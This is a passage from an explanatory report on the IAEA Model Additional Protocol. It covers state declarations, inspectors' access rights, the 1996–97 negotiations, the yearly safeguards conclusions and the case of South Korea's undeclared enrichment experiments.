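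Annex II is a longer list of equipment and non-nuclear materials whose export the state must report. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporting state reported. The text approved in 1997 misstated this rule by referring to the importing state's own export reports. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), a one-page list of corrections, changed the wording so that a state confirms information provided "by another State".

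If the agency thinks a place outside a nuclear site might be connected with the site, it can also ask the state to describe the activities there, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. The agency can ask the state to clarify or expand on anything in the declaration.

A protocol of this kind would have obliged Iraq to report the uranium concentrate from Al Qaim, the workshops that made separators and centrifuge rotors, and what it was doing with its exempted uranium. It is less clear whether Iraq would have had to declare Al Atheer, because the definition of fuel-cycle research does not mention weapon design and neither annex includes equipment for making the weapon itself.

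Iraq might have lied in these declarations too, as it did in its earlier ones, but a state that wants to hide something has to keep many more statements consistent with one another and with what its trading partners report. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) explain in *Panel Discussion*, a summary of a meeting of safeguards specialists, that analysts compare a state's declared manufacturing and trade with its declared nuclear programme. A country that makes or buys more than its programme needs then has to account for the difference. The specialists also note that states sometimes leave out components of larger plants, or a part sent to a laboratory, because they think reporting them is unnecessary. Another weakness they describe is that Annex II covers equipment but not technology, so a state need not report sending centrifuge designs abroad.

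### Where inspectors may go

The protocol limits when inspectors can visit, contrary to the common belief that they can come at any time. The agency must give written notice of each visit, normally at least 24 hours ahead, stating its reasons and what the inspectors will do. Inspectors may come only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If they are already visiting a site for an inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

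Article 5 provides for access to any location the agency specifies, with no exception for military bases, but the agency needs a stronger reason to visit some places than others.

| Place | Permitted ground | Minimum notice | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selective checks that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours, or 2 during another visit to the site | No substitute |
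| Declared mines, unrefined uranium, exempted material and waste | Selective checks that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours | No substitute |
| Decommissioned facilities | Confirming that they are decommissioned | 24 hours | No substitute |
| Other declared places, such as workshops and research centres | A question or inconsistency in the state's information | 24 hours | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
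| Any other location the agency specifies | A question or inconsistency, with environmental sampling first | 24 hours | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

Inspectors do not need to suspect anything to request access to a location within a site. Had the protocol been in force in Iraq, inspectors on a routine inspection at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the laboratory where Iraq was separating plutonium and entered it two hours later.

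The state itself defines the boundary of a "site" in the design information for a nuclear facility, and it might be tempted to draw that boundary tightly. Article 18 limits this by including nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores, certain hot cells and buildings connected with the manufacturing activities in Annex I. The state can still include or leave out other buildings, and this considerably affects how easily inspectors can enter them.

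The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Rosenthal and colleagues found no definition of either word in the text or the negotiating records, and some governments did not understand the difference between the two. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that inspectors should not treat visits to check declarations like nuclear accounting, in which the agency reaches a statistical conclusion about every material balance. "Selective" is also undefined, although the negotiators rejected random selection. In practice, the Secretariat chooses the places. It told the negotiators that, to save money, it would normally visit other parts of a site only during routine inspections.

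The protocol also sets no precise threshold for a "question" or "inconsistency". The Secretariat decides whether one exists, after consulting the state as far as is practical. The agency can pursue signs that a state has left something out of its declaration, as well as errors in what it declared. Before requesting a visit, the agency must normally give the state a chance to explain. It can skip that step if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not reach a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

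These rules give the agency considerable discretion, which the Board can limit through the safeguards budget or by giving orders to the Director General. A state must provide access to any place on a site, and to declared mines, unrefined uranium, exempted material, waste and decommissioned facilities. It can argue that it is unable to provide access to other declared places or to undeclared locations, for instance because its constitution protects private property, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but the Board may find that a state that keeps them out has broken its obligations.

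Short-notice access is of limited use if it covers only places the state has declared. A proposed nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow visits at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Article 5 of the protocol also covers undeclared places.

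### What inspectors may do on a visit

Article 6 lets inspectors look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors on sites, at mines and stores of nuclear material, and at declared workshops and research centres elsewhere. On a site, they may also apply seals. At mines and stores, they may also count items, measure the material and read records of where it came from and went. At the workshops and research centres, they may also examine relevant production and shipping records.

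Inspectors have the fewest rights at an undeclared location, where they must start with environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question unresolved, and any further measures need the state's agreement. Sampling first makes sense at a suspected enrichment plant, where uranium particles are likely to settle on surfaces. It is less suited to a factory that makes equipment but has never handled nuclear material.

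The protocol gives inspectors no express right to interview people and no general right to search files or computers. They can ask the state for clarification, but a scientist may know more than the official escorting them. In September 2005 the IAEA told its Board that, given Iran's past concealment, it needed access to individuals, procurement documents and dual-use equipment beyond what the safeguards agreement and the protocol formally required.

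A state may also ask for "managed access" under Article 7, meaning arrangements for a visit that prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, meet safety or security requirements, or protect commercial information. It may tell the agency in advance where it expects to need them. The arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing at the place is undeclared, or from resolving the question that brought them there.

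The United States and the agency agreed on examples of managed access at American locations. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to part of a location. The United States can also exclude activities of direct national security significance, which a non-nuclear-weapon state cannot do.

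In a workshop, managed access might mean covering a machine whose design is a trade secret while letting inspectors see how many rotor tubes it produces. This is difficult when inspectors need the secret itself, such as a component's exact dimensions, to tell what the component is for. Article 7 favours the inspectors in principle, but has no special procedure for settling disagreements over how much they need to see.

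Article 9 covers wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points to look for undeclared activity across a region. The agency cannot use it until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures, and the agency has consulted the state. An inventory by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, last updated in October 2024, still described wide-area sampling as requiring Board approval. Sampling at a specified location does not require it.

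The agency must also report back to the state. It must describe what it did within 60 days of a visit, and share any results that concern a question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them. It gives the state its overall conclusions once a year.

### Visas, communications and confidential information

A state can hinder inspectors without openly refusing them, for example by delaying their visas. Article 12 requires it to issue a visa within one month of the agency's request. The visa must allow repeated entry and last at least a year, and the state must renew it for as long as the inspector is assigned there. Article 11 simplifies the approval of inspectors. Once the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the state has three months to reject that person. If it does not, the inspector may work there, so a state can no longer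 block inspectors by failing to reply.

Inspectors must be able to communicate freely with the agency's offices, including by satellite. The same right covers automatic transmissions from cameras and other monitoring equipment, though the state and the agency must take account of the need to protect sensitive information. If either wants more detailed rules on how to apply the protocol, the two have 90 days to agree on them. The agency can use its powers in the meantime, so a state cannot postpone visits by prolonging the talks.

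The agency must protect the secrets it learns. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" with rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. In March 1997 the Board broadly endorsed the Secretariat's proposed rules but asked the Secretariat to consider suggestions for strengthening them. The Secretariat had also adopted guidelines to keep environmental samples anonymous while laboratories analyse them.

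### A research reactor and a centrifuge workshop

A hypothetical non-nuclear-weapon state has one research reactor and a workshop that makes rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside a gas centrifuge. The workshop has never held uranium. The government has no enrichment plant and has announced no plan to build one.

With only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state gives the agency the reactor's design and regular accounts of its fuel. Inspectors check the fuel and the records at the reactor's strategic points. The state does not have to report the workshop, and inspectors have no routine right to enter it, even if it is next door to the reactor. If they learned about it from a newspaper, they could ask the government to explain it or invite them in, but they would need a special inspection to insist on access.

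If the state now brings a protocol into force, it has 180 days to send a map of the reactor site and a description of each building there. It must also give the workshop's location and scale of operations, because Annex I lists rotor tubes. The declaration must include any government-funded centrifuge research and approved plans for the next ten years.

Suppose the workshop makes 2,000 tubes a year, but the state reports no exports and no plans for enrichment. Nothing it has declared explains where the tubes go. Making them is lawful, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as an order the workshop has not yet shipped. But the agency can now ask the government whether its declaration is complete.

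If the workshop is beside the reactor, it will normally count as part of the site, and inspectors could have visited it during a routine inspection at two hours' notice, even without an unresolved question. If it is in an industrial park elsewhere, they need the unresolved question and must give 24 hours' notice. If the government were unable to let them in, it could then offer another way to satisfy them.

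The activities listed for visits to the more distant workshop include examining production and shipping records, the obvious way to trace 2,000 missing tubes. The list for places on a site does not mention such records. Inspectors could enter the workshop beside the reactor more easily, but they would have to ask the state for its records as a clarification of its declaration.

Suppose the workshop instead makes only centrifuge bearings and end caps. Annex I covers the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of complete centrifuges, so the state would not have to declare this work under that heading. It would have to report exports of these parts, because they are in Annex II. Both lists appear in the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which covers 13 non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Union. Its export list includes bellows, bearings,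 end caps, motor stators and centrifuge housings. If the workshop sold all its bearings at home, the state might not report them to the agency at all.

Finally, suppose the government hides a rotor workshop completely. The agency might suspect it after another state reports exporting centrifuge parts to a company in the country. If the agency knows the address, it can request access to take samples. Clean samples would not settle the question, since no uranium was ever there, so inspectors could then look around the building. If the agency does not know the address, it would first need to find the workshop from trade reports, satellite images or other information, because the protocol gives it no right to search the country building by building.

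### Can the Board update the lists?

The bearings fall outside Annex I because of how the negotiators drew up the list in the 1990s, and the Board can change that list quickly under Article 16. The Board first sets up an advisory working group of experts, open to all member states. If the Board then amends either annex, the change takes effect four months later in every protocol based on the model. No state has to sign or ratify the change, because each accepted this procedure when it joined.

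Such an amendment could affect access as well as declarations. If the Board added centrifuge bearings to Annex I, states would have to declare the workshops that make them, and inspectors could visit those workshops to resolve a question. But the Board cannot use Article 16 to shorten notice periods or create new grounds for a visit. A separate rule applies if the Board decides that another substance counts as nuclear material. That decision takes effect under a state's protocol only once the state has accepted it.

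The Board had not used this power by May 2023, when Sevini and colleagues confirmed that both annexes were unchanged since 1997. It appears not to have used it since. Annex II came from a Nuclear Suppliers Group control list, which the group has revised many times. By 2019 the group had added ten entries that Annex II lacked, including neutron detectors, heat exchangers and special valves for centrifuge plants.

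One of the entries missing from Annex II is equipment for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride, the feed material for electromagnetic separation, which was Iraq's preferred route to a bomb. The suppliers added the equipment to their list in 2000, but a state with a protocol still does not have to report exporting it under Annex II.

Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, describes a study at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that examined 38 technologies and presented 12 as case studies. Some are newer technologies, such as electrorefiners, which separate material from used fuel by a process that Annex II does not cover. Others have entries that are out of date. The entry for reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so exporters may report too many pumps or too few. Mayhew also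 sees a case for removing items such as nuclear-grade graphite, which is now so much easier to obtain that reports on it may no longer be of much use to the agency.

The one serious attempt to review the lists failed. In 2006 the Secretariat suggested that Committee 25, a committee of member states, recommend a working group to the Board, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew attributes the failure partly to politics, which had driven the committee's work from the start, and argues that technical experts should handle the lists. That would help, but the Board would still have to make the political decisions to create the group and approve its advice.

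States also have practical reasons to hesitate. An amendment binds them internationally without ratification, but they may have to change their own laws or regulations before they can collect the new information from companies. Sevini and colleagues mention this concern and add that the Secretariat and member states would each prefer the other to move first. They suggest that the Secretariat begin with informal talks among countries that have the relevant technology and gradually bring in others, with the Board setting up a formal group only near the end. Mayhew warns that the longer Article 16 goes unused, the more political any attempt to use it will become.

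### When a protocol takes effect

Under Article 17, a protocol enters into force on signature or after ratification, depending on the state's own law. Before then, the state can declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally, so that inspectors can use the wider powers while a parliament is still considering the protocol. The Director General must promptly inform all member states of this declaration. The article does not require the state to set a date for ratification, and it has no rule on how provisional application ends.

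## What did states obtain in exchange for their agreement?

The protocol has different rules for nuclear sites and private workshops, and for states with and without nuclear weapons, because of bargains governments struck while drafting it. On 14 June 1996 the Board gave the drafting to an open committee, Committee 24. According to the IAEA, 61 states and two intergovernmental organisations attended its first meetings, from 2 to 4 July. The committee met again in October, January and April, and the Board approved its text without change on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes this speed to the nearly complete draft the Secretariat supplied at the start.

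The nuclear-weapon states tended to favour strict measures, which would place little burden on their industries. Germany, Japan and other non-nuclear-weapon states with large civil industries worried about the expense and about inspectors entering private companies. The developing countries of the Group of 77 feared that money for inspections would come out of the technical assistance they received from the agency. India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba had only item-specific agreements, and they mainly wanted to keep the new measures from applying to them.

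### Sharing the burden with the nuclear-weapon states

At the Board meeting that created the committee, 32 states discussed the Secretariat's draft, and all but four raised "universality", the diplomats' term for the demand that every state contribute. Algeria complained that developing countries would "once again bear the brunt of the new constraints". Japan wanted a legal document that gave all states equal responsibility. It had made much the same complaint in 1967 about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty.

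The demand was easier to defend on grounds of fairness than as a way to detect violations. Nuclear-weapon states may lawfully keep nuclear material outside safeguards, so finding such material in those states would not reveal a violation. Russia added that the five countries had so many facilities that inspecting them would be enormously expensive. But Spain pointed out that inspectors looking for a hidden programme in one country need active help from others. For instance, a nuclear-weapon state could show inspectors where to look by reporting its equipment exports.

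Brazil proposed that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. The final text has no such threshold. A threshold would have spared the first states to join from carrying burdens that others avoided, but it would also have delayed every protocol until enough states had joined. If it had counted protocols in force, inspectors would still not have had the new powers anywhere in September 2002.

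In October 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states joined India in arguing that the protocol's title should mention only comprehensive agreements, which would have left them out. Belgium suggested a foreword under which each of the five would identify the measures it could apply. By January most of them had decided to accept some measures, and the committee's chairman announced an understanding that the five would tell the Board what they were offering before it decided on the protocol. Commitments on both sides would proceed with "a certain degree of parallelism".

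Britain presented wording for the foreword that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked out, and the United States warned that it was the most they would accept. Under this wording, each of the five would choose measures that served the protocol's non-proliferation aims and were consistent with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Australia added "efficiency" to those aims, a term that covered practical matters such as inspectors' visas. It also wanted the text to say that each nuclear-weapon state would consult the agency before choosing, but China and Russia objected and the chairman dropped the phrase.

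Germany was among the states that needed persuading. It initially stalled and opposed some of the measures, according to a 1998 conference paper by Oliver Meier quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues. It took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change Germany's position, after which political leaders overruled the economic objections.

At the Board's special session in May 1997, each nuclear-weapon state set out its offer.

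| State | Offer in May 1997 | Complementary access? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All provisions, except for information or locations of direct national security significance | Yes, outside the exception |
| France and the United Kingdom | Measures for activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, and measures to improve efficiency | Yes |
| Russia and China | Measures for activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states | No |

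Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without these commitments. But the commitments were only promises to negotiate agreements later, with no deadlines.

States with comprehensive agreements had no such choice of measures, but no government proposed that they be obliged to join. Parts of the foreword could suggest an obligation, since it refers to protocols "that are to be concluded", but Rosenthal and colleagues consider this suggestion ambiguous at most.

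### Why India, Pakistan and Israel resisted

India and Pakistan objected that the new measures were meant for countries with comprehensive agreements. Neither country had ever promised to declare all its nuclear material, so inspectors had no complete declaration to check. India told the Board that extending the measures to countries like itself "had no basis in law". Israel praised the aim of detecting hidden programmes but considered it legally irrelevant to item-specific agreements.

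This was a reasonable reading of those agreements, and the other states did not really dispute it. Germany acknowledged that such countries had no legal duty to declare all their nuclear activities, and said the aim was to enlist their support, not to compel them to make the same sacrifices. India, Pakistan and Cuba were not reassured. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate that roughly three-quarters of what the three said in the committee concerned this issue.

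The four states with only item-specific agreements failed to keep themselves out of the protocol's text, but nothing in it binds them. The title refers to any safeguards agreement, and under the foreword the Director General is to negotiate with other states "that are prepared to accept" some of the measures. Egypt, Syria and Jordan wanted to delete "that are prepared". India wanted the whole sentence removed but ended up defending those words because they made clear that joining was voluntary. When the Board approved the protocol, all four states with item-specific agreements said it was not relevant to them, although Israel promised to look for measures that might be.

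The effort to include states without comprehensive agreements also affected how the protocol describes its purpose. Early drafts of the preamble mentioned assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The chairman removed this so that the preamble would suit those states. The aim remains in the articles on access, where it has legal force.

### What the Secretariat gave up

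The United States wanted states to report trade in "dual-use" equipment, which is useful for making a bomb but also has ordinary industrial uses. The Secretariat's first draft, in November 1995, allowed the Board to draw up a list. By May 1996 the draft no longer had a separate dual-use category, though its list of manufacturing activities still included the dual-use materials beryllium, boron-10 and tritium.

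Japan wanted tritium removed, arguing that it was for hydrogen bombs, which no state could make without first having atomic bombs, so safeguards that prevented atomic bombs would be enough. Australia and others disagreed, because tritium is also used in "boosted" atomic bombs, which a competent newcomer might be able to build. The Secretariat added that tritium is a sign of nuclear material somewhere. Australia's side had the better technical argument, but too few states supported it. The committee left out all three materials, and the chairman could only encourage states to report them voluntarily.

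The Secretariat also wanted states to declare the annual output and capacity of each factory on the list. The United States supported this because a large gap between a factory's capacity and its declared output might point to hidden work. Brazil considered the figures sensitive, Belgium thought companies would be reluctant to release actual output, and Germany argued that rough estimates would be enough. Under the final text, states declare only the "scale of operations". The committee also dropped maintenance firms from the list, although the Secretariat had argued that a state using sensitive equipment would need it serviced even if the state made none of its own.

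On imports, the Secretariat had already abandoned its 1992 plan for physical checks on equipment. In the committee, it asked for information on export licences and, where available, on actual exports and imports. Germany, Spain, Switzerland and Egypt opposed any reports on imports, while Austria wanted importing states to say where and how they would use each item. Under the compromise, importing states need only confirm other states' export reports on request, so an import can go unreported if the exporting country doesn't report it.

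The Secretariat dropped some proposals before the committee met. In February 1995 it suggested that states describe the commercial, industrial and military sites near their nuclear ones. No government commented on this at the Board's March meeting, but the Secretariat left it out of the next version of its proposals in May. It also dropped a reference to research at universities and a plan to use information on dual-use equipment to look for signs of weapons work. All that remained was the agency's narrower right to ask about places that might be connected with a nuclear site.

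The most important compromise concerned the grounds for access. The Secretariat had deliberately set no general test for a visit, arguing that the Board could stop any abuse. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted to limit visits to cases where the agency had an unresolved question or inconsistency, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". In 1995, Brazil had already objected that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which could face inspection even though most of their work might have nothing to do with nuclear energy.

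Australia, Greece, Sweden and others replied that this limit would defeat the purpose of the protocol. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites, since any building there might house covert work. But it warned that inspectors would be "fighting the last war" if they could not also deal with undeclared sites.

After the October meetings, the chairman suggested that inspectors should need a question or inconsistency to justify access only at places where the state had declared no nuclear material. This was politically acceptable because governments already regulated most places with nuclear material, while the other places were generally private businesses. The proposal gave inspectors the access they had lacked at Tuwaitha, and countries with large industries some protection for ordinary companies.

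The committee rejected Brazil's word "significant" because a state could have used it to challenge every request. But in June 1995 the Secretariat had reassured the Board that it did not expect to ask for access to equipment makers' premises. Rosenthal and colleagues worry that such statements make visits hard to justify and could encourage lax enforcement.

### Private premises and the Chemical Weapons Convention

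A government can usually make a nuclear plant admit inspectors because it already regulates the plant closely. It may have no such power over a machine shop, whose owner may have a constitutional right to refuse a search. The Secretariat's first draft required access to most places without nuclear material only after taking into account a state's constitutional obligations on property rights and "searches and seizures".

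Several states wanted broader exceptions. Germany and Belgium suggested subjecting declarations, as well as visits, to national law, and Egypt proposed a general reference to constitutions and "the demands of sovereignty". The Secretariat warned that an exception for national law would let a state pass laws that neutralised the protocol. Australia, supported by the United States, France and others, argued that a state could not join a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to avoid its duties. Spain accepted that international law came first, but said that provisions contrary to constitutional rules on private property were still unacceptable.

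In October 1996 the Secretariat suggested removing all references to constitutions and instead following the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning those weapons. A state that gave less than full access would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors by other means. The committee adopted this rule for places without nuclear material and for reports on some private research. Under the preamble, the agency is to respect the rights of individuals at all places.

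Mexico feared that "every reasonable effort" was vague enough to create loopholes, and Australia would have preferred "all possible measures". Britain and the chairman therefore stressed that the phrase imposed a serious obligation. It binds governments less than a guarantee of entry would, but more than a general constitutional exception would have. If an owner lawfully refuses to admit inspectors, the government must still help them answer their question, for example by letting them take samples next door.

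The Chemical Weapons Convention had for several years influenced the effort to strengthen IAEA safeguards. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, suggested borrowing its rules on access to more places and records, sampling, the approval of inspectors, multiple-entry visas and inspectors' communications. The Group of 77 was generally opposed, but the protocol contains versions of all five. Governments had just accepted the convention, so they could not easily reject its methods in principle. However, the protocol could not copy the convention's equal treatment of states, because the convention bans chemical weapons for every party, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons.

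States also bargained over what they could conceal from inspectors. Germany wanted managed access to cover classified information, especially centrifuge designs, which it had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands to keep secret. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it liked. An intermediate draft listed "national security interests" as a possible reason for managed access, but Australia considered the phrase too open to interpretation. The committee replaced it with a narrower category, information that could help others make weapons. Although the state decides which information is sensitive, the agency determines what inspectors need to do.

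### The American and Indian protocols

The United States obtained a national security exclusion in its protocol, which it signed in June 1998. The protocol contains the model's provisions, but the United States need not apply them where they would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. The United States decides when the exclusion applies.

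The Senate consented to ratification on 31 March 2004. It required the president to certify that the government would have rules for using the exclusion and managed access, and would assess which sites were vulnerable. Congress passed the necessary domestic law in December 2006. That law requires the government to seek a search warrant if the owner of a private site refuses to admit inspectors. This leaves American officials and courts to resolve the constitutional problem that Committee 24 discussed.

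The US protocol took effect on 6 January 2009. The United States had promised the most in 1997 but was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring a protocol into force. Japan had told the committee that it attached great importance to parallelism, yet its own protocol had already been in force for nine years. Inspectors were never likely to learn much about proliferation from visits to American companies. The American commitment was useful mainly for showing other countries that American firms would face similar paperwork and visits, but for most of those nine years Japanese companies had only a promise of this to rely on.

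India's protocol, in force since July 2014, requires much less. India reports nuclear exports and makes it easier for inspectors to obtain visas and communicate with the agency. It does not have to declare its mines, fuel-cycle research or equipment factories, and it does not grant complementary access. India had insisted in 1997 that the model was not relevant to it, but accepted this version as part of a wider bargain in which the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it in 2008 from the rule against nuclear sales to countries without comprehensive safeguards. The model's flexible foreword made it possible to bring India in with this limited version, which gives inspectors little information about India's own nuclear industry.

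### Why the talks succeeded

Rosenthal and colleagues give much of the credit to American leadership, backed by the White House, and to Blix and the Secretariat's technical staff. They also emphasise the offers from the nuclear-weapon states and the willingness of states that wanted cheap, light inspections to compromise with those that wanted strong ones. Events outside the negotiations helped too. Iraq and North Korea had alarmed governments, and Iraq's defeat left it unable to influence the debate. More encouragingly, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, China and France joined in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil were moving towards a joint inspection agency.

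Iraq's weakness was probably the hardest of these conditions to repeat. A state whose conduct prompts stricter rules can usually dispute the evidence and rally allies against the rules. But Iraq had lost a war, and inspectors had seen its plants and seized its files. The good news was also specific to the period. Once China and France had joined the treaty, for example, non-nuclear-weapon states could ask all five nuclear powers to contribute as fellow members. American influence also depended partly on the period, since Russia was no longer a Cold War rival and was willing to make its own offer.

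The Secretariat's preparation depended less on the circumstances of the time. The Secretariat spent years testing techniques and consulting governments before the committee met, and another agency could do the same without waiting for a crisis. Negotiators in another field could also treat closely regulated sites differently from private businesses. The most powerful states could, in principle, make similar offers again, but the offers other governments accepted in 1997 had no deadline. After waiting almost twelve years for the American protocol to take effect, those governments would have good reason to ask for firmer terms next time.

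## What have inspectors found or concluded with the wider powers?

The best-documented violation linked to an additional protocol was in South Korea, which in 2004 disclosed secret enrichment experiments along with its first declaration. For most states, the wider powers result in a yearly report from the Secretariat on whether it has seen any sign of hidden nuclear work.

### How the yearly conclusions differ

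The Secretariat evaluates every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The wording of its conclusion depends on the type of agreement, as the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the strongest possible conclusion is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If the state also has an additional protocol and the Secretariat has finished its evaluation, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.

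Syria shows how little the narrower wording can cover. It had no protocol in 2019, and the agency thought it very likely that a building at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed in 2007, had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Secretariat still concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). That conclusion did not cover anything Syria had left undeclared.

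To draw the broader conclusion, the Secretariat must find that no declared material has gone missing and that there is no sign of undeclared material or activities. It checks for missing material by comparing the state's accounts, plant designs and protocol declarations with what inspectors saw. It looks for undeclared material or activities by checking whether the declared programme fits everything else it knows about the state, including information from outside sources. It must also make any complementary access visits it considers necessary and resolve every inconsistency it has found.

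The IAEA reported these results for 2024:

| Agreements in force | What the Secretariat concluded | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
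| Item-specific agreement | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary-offer agreement | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | 5 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | No conclusion | 15 |

A small quantities protocol is a separate arrangement that suspends most inspection procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. The Board tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, and the Secretariat no longer draws conclusions for states that still use the original version.

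For 2025, 75 states had the broader conclusion and another 63 with a protocol were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The figures for 2019 were 69 and 62, so the number under evaluation has hardly changed. A state can wait for years without being under particular suspicion, because the evaluation can't end until it has supplied complete information and answered the agency's questions. In 2019 the states still waiting included Iran, but also Fiji and the Marshall Islands.

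A state can also lose the broader conclusion without any evidence that it has cheated. Libya lost it for 2019 because inspectors could not check material it had declared under its protocol at one location. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The Secretariat has some discretion. In 2019 inspectors missed a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea, but the Secretariat still drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine.

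### Protocol visits and routine inspections

Complementary access accounts for a small part of inspectors' work. Inspectors made 183 such visits in 2018 and 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The 2018 visits were about 6 per cent of that year's 3,011 field checks. The IAEA's one-page summary for 2023 lists 3,136 checks but doesn't count protocol visits separately. The small number of visits is consistent with the rule against systematic checking, and suggests that the extra information is more useful to the agency than the extra visits.

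States with the broader conclusion can receive fewer routine inspections. For example, used reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state needs a separation plant to extract it for a bomb. If the agency is reasonably confident that the state has no hidden separation plant, it can check the fuel less often. The agency calls the adjusted mix of old and new measures "integrated safeguards".

The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 67 states in 2019. Jordan and Turkey had received the broader conclusion but were not yet under integrated safeguards, and Libya remained only partly under them after losing the conclusion. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, as Shimizu (2026) noted with satisfaction in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*.

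### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1975 and its additional protocol on 19 February 2004. The IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), describes what came to light around the time the protocol took effect.

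The agency found the first clue in November 1997, when samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul contained two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium. Nothing South Korea had declared explained them. Sampling in hot cells was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with the government until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the agency asked for an explanation that December. On 31 March 2004, the government admitted that scientists had separated plutonium at the site.

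Meanwhile, the agency had become interested in a laser research centre in Daejeon, run by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). It asked for voluntary access in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors got in only in March 2004, after the protocol took effect, and even then the government would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration. The government still maintained that the laser work involved no nuclear material.

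The declaration of 23 August 2004 contradicted this. KAERI scientists had enriched uranium in early 2000 by vaporising the metal and using lasers to separate out the uranium-235. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams at an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent, with some reaching 77 per cent. The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI had worried about keeping the experiments secret once the protocol was in force, and confessed to the science ministry late that month.

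Inspectors arrived within a week and made two more trips by early November. They examined records, took samples, sealed equipment and interviewed scientists. They learned that about 14 KAERI scientists had taken part in at least ten related experiments since 1993, authorised only by the institute's president. They also found uranium conversion work that the August declaration had omitted.

| Undeclared activity | Date | Quantity | How it came to light |
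|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide used; the product was barely above natural enrichment | The agency asked about it after reading open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Under 40 mg in solution, by South Korea's estimate | Environmental samples |
| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections after the first protocol declaration |
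| Laser enrichment | 2000 | About 200 mg of enriched uranium | The first protocol declaration |

These amounts were tiny. A bomb needs roughly 20 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the laser experiments had produced about a hundred-thousandth of that, at a much lower average enrichment. But the experiments showed that South Korean scientists could enrich uranium and had kept it from the agency. In the plutonium case, South Korea also falsely told the agency in 1983 that it had discarded the fuel assembly unirradiated. Scientists had irradiated it for 82 days and then dissolved it.

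On 26 November 2004 the Board described the failure to report these activities as "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the work had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. The chair also concluded that events in South Korea "demonstrate the utility of the Additional Protocol" (IAEA, 2004).

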